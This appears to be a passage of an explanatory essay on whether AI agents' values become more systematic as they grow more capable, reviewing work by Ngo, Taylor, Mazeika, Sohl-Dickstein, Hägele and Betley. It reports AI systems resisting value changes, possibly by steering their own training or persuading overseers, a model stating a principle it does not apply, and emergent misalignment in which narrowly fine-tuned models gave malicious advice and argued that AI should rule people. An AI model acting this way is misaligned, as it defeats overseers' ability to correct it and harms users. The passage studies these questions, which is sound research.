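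An agent that reasons about broad goals may not value them for their own sake. For example, an agent that cares only about Alice and Bob may find it convenient to aim for a stronger economy once it starts planning at the scale of whole countries. One commenter argued that an ideal agent would remember that the economy was only a means of helping Alice and Bob, and Ngo agreed. But the commenter thought people often forget this because human values tend to drift, while Ngo thought broader values often replace narrower ones because they are better defined.

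### Neither independent nor identical

Taylor thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without giving all agents the same goals. This view, known as the obliqueness thesis, lies between two simpler positions, both of which she rejects. One is that all agents would end up with the same goals if they became intelligent enough. The other is Yudkowsky's strong version of the orthogonality thesis. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky's version adds that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal.

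One of Taylor's arguments relies on logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. The market's probability for any provable statement eventually approaches 1. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, different markets may settle on different probabilities for it, much as two thoughtful people may settle on different values. But that probability must still fit with the market's other probabilities, and nobody can be sure in advance which statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Taylor concludes that we can't neatly divide an agent that reasons this way into beliefs that converge as it thinks and values that stay fixed.

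Another of Taylor's arguments bears more directly on systematicity. As people think about what they value, they tend to notice that cases they had treated differently are alike. For example, someone might believe that their survival depends on keeping the same atoms, then change their mind on learning that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable. Taylor observes that such conclusions are more popular among those who have thought about them most. This is some evidence that reflection makes values more systematic, but people who already like abstract principles may be the ones who spend longest on such questions.

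Like Ngo, Taylor argues that a change of ontology can leave an agent with no satisfactory way to translate its goals. A commenter replied that past failures to find a general method of translation are weak evidence that none exists. Taylor says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found such a method. But even if she is right, an agent's goals could change as it became more intelligent and still not form a hierarchy.

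### The pull of existing goals

An agent usually has a good reason not to change its goals. If the ranger wants to save injured squirrels, she can expect to save fewer of them once she cares only about healthy populations. *Coalitional agency* traces this point to Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would all have a reason to protect those goals. Ngo uses the term "conservatism" for the tendency to preserve existing goals and values, and treats it as the main force opposing systematization.

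Complete conservatism would serve an agent badly, though. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven. He becomes much more intelligent and concludes that souls, heaven and hell don't exist. If his goal could never change, he would have to base all his decisions on elaborate stories in which God existed. He would do better to drop the goal or adopt a related one, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. So Ngo expects most agents to both conserve and systematize their goals to some degree.

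In a neural network, the training rule makes sudden changes less likely because each step moves the weights only slightly. But small changes in weights can still produce large changes in values. Similarly, someone who has valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian and value it only when it increases welfare. She keeps nearly all her old concepts and behaves as before on most days, but she will now lie when she thinks it useful. Ngo suggests that researchers would need to measure conservatism by which parts of a network cause its outputs, not by how far its weights have moved.

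To resist a change, an agent also needs some control over how it changes. Developers train today's models without asking for their consent. *Coalitional agency* suggests that future systems might influence their own training by choosing the data, by controlling what they explore or think about during training, or by persuading the people in charge. Until then, training may change a model's values even if the model has a goal of preserving them.

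Goals can also become simpler by becoming narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. An AI that wants to acquire resources might train for a long time on tasks where money is the only resource. The goal of acquiring money would then earn just as much reward, and if that goal is simpler to represent, the broader one might disappear.

Systematization could even encourage this. Suppose an agent has ten values that take 20 bits each, then finds a 30-bit principle that covers nine of them. The total falls from 200 bits to 50, but the tenth value now makes up 40% of the total instead of 10%. An agent with a strong preference for simplicity might discard that value. Its goals would be simpler, but the agent would have lost something it cared about without finding a principle behind it.

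### Would it end in squiggles?

A squiggle maximizer, formerly called a paperclip maximizer, is a hypothetical AI that wants only to fill the universe with some tiny, meaningless shape. It would be an extreme case of value systematization, in which a single trivial goal replaces every earlier one.

Ngo gives several reasons to doubt that systematization must go this far. An AI system would start with goals related to its training tasks, and a universe of squiggles would be worthless by the standard of those goals. A system even as conservative as a person would hesitate to change so radically, and Ngo expects early systems to be more conservative than people because they have more room for complicated values. In the terms of *Coalitional agency*, an agent would become a squiggle maximizer only if its wish to systematize had unlimited power over its other goals.

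Ngo also doubts that the simplest goals are about tiny patterns. How simple a goal is depends on the concepts an agent already has, and even a superintelligence would need concepts at many scales, since it couldn't predict elections or ecosystems one molecule at a time. "Maximise power" might therefore be about as simple as "maximise squiggles", and much closer to what the AI was trained to do. He suggests that "maximise human flourishing" might not be much more complex.

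This reply to the squiggle scenario seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because an AI that wanted power above all could be just as dangerous. Ngo acknowledges that his argument from conservatism mainly counts against squiggles, not against other goals that people would dislike. He also points out that a simpler goal may not make the whole mind simpler. A utilitarian's goal is short to describe, but she may need very complicated plans to act on it.

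### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Researchers can test some of these ideas by asking language models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) required 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate how often a model preferred one to the other.

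They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and chose the values that best predicted the model's choices according to the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the function that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

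Larger models' choices fitted this formula better and formed fewer cycles. Random preferences would produce a cycle in about a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models' preferences did so in below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing each gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

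These results are mainly about coherence. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so predicting most of the choices from 500 utilities and 500 variances is impressive. But a ranking can be free of contradictions even if every position in it is a separate fact, like the weights the first-aider gave her 20 rules.

A smaller experiment by Mazeika and colleagues bears more directly on systematicity. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One starting situation might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting situations should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' preferences fit this pattern more closely, and the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. This suggests that the models valued some situations for what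 they lead to, so part of their ranking could be derived from the rest. However, deriving the value of a means from the value of an end is a smaller step toward systematic goals than finding one principle behind many separate ends.

Other results suggest that the models' values were not very systematic. The choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Yet the same model may deny valuing people differently by country if someone asks it directly. A model whose preferences followed from a principle of equal worth would not make such choices, so GPT-4o seems able to state the principle without applying it.

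The ten-to-one figure may exaggerate this preference, though. The researchers calculated exchange rates by fitting a separate curve, a ln N + b, to the utility of N lives in each country. If a model is not very sensitive to the number of lives, a slight preference for one country produces a large ratio. For instance, if a is 0.1 for both countries and the variances add up to 1, a model that favours Japan in only 59% of choices between equal numbers of lives would appear to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. The models also had no option to say that two outcomes were equally good.

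Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to conservatism. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how highly the model rated those futures. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to reversals of their strongest preferences. But the researchers caution that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. Models may also have learned this attitude from people, who generally dislike the idea of someone rewriting their values.

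The preferences of larger models were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlapped. That seems more likely than the models all having discovered the same moral principles, especially given the exchange rates.

### Are smarter agents a hotter mess?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He pointed out that people are probably the cleverest animals on earth, yet we constantly pursue inconsistent goals and undermine our own plans.

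In a small survey, he asked five scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. Within each category, the more intelligent the first group judged something to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. This weakens Ngo's comparison of intelligent minds with high-functioning organisations, since the organisations that seemed more intelligent also tended to seem less coherent.

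This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. The scientists disagreed widely about coherence. They might also have rated more intelligent creatures as less coherent because it was harder to see what those creatures were trying to do. An agent could also become less coherent and still achieve more. Suppose its ability rises from 10 to 100 while the share of that ability it applies consistently falls from 80% to 30%. Its effective ability rises from 8 to 30.

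Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the researchers. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

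The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that did not fully explain the pattern. Among a model's answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent than those with shorter reasoning, although about as many of them were right.

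Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Increasing the size reduced bias much faster than variance. In effect, the networks' ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently.

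Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a larger one has 10 for each. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the larger model's answers vary less and its total error is a fifth as large. The measure is still useful for predicting what kind of mistakes the larger model will make, but not for judging how chaotic the model is.

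The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers think training had rewarded roughly the right things. They expect that if training rewarded the wrong goal, bias would dominate the errors of very capable models, because variance would shrink while the wrong goal remained. So the experiments provide little evidence about how consistently a model would pursue a bad goal that its training had encouraged.

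These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between two options, which takes one step, and combined repeated answers into an average preference. Hägele and colleagues measured how much separate attempts at a task differed, often on tasks that took many steps. When they averaged E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias did not change. A model could therefore have stable preferences on average and still behave erratically when it acts on them.

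Neither team measured systematicity in Ngo's sense. A mathematician may have a well-organised theory and still make random slips when she uses it. A systematic agent might even make more slips if it works out what to do from first principles. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip, a chain of 20 steps has an 82% chance of containing none, and a chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance. An agent that had memorised what to do would avoid this problem in familiar cases, as would a systematic agent that stored its conclusions.

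### Learning to be bad in general

Experiments on emergent misalignment bear more directly on whether training favours broad dispositions over narrow ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer requests for code with insecure code, without warning the user. When they then asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should rule over people. They trained another model on equally insecure code, but in its training examples the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't become malicious in general, so the first model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

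Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then compared how easily a model learns a general bad disposition and a narrow one. Ordinary training on bad medical advice produced models that behaved badly on other subjects too. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general disposition also achieved a lower loss on the training examples for the same size of change to the model. Varma and colleagues explained grokking in a similar way, arguing that training favours whichever mechanism achieves more with smaller weights.

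Of all these results, this is probably the closest to value systematization, because a single disposition accounts for bad behaviour in many areas. But that disposition may not have developed from the model's narrower habits. The original training data included many stories about villains and arguments among unpleasant people, so the model probably already had a general concept of bad character, and the new training only had to make it act on that concept. The experiments also don't show that more intelligent models are more likely to generalise in this way. Betley and colleagues' models often gave normal answers, so a model can acquire a broad disposition without following it consistently.
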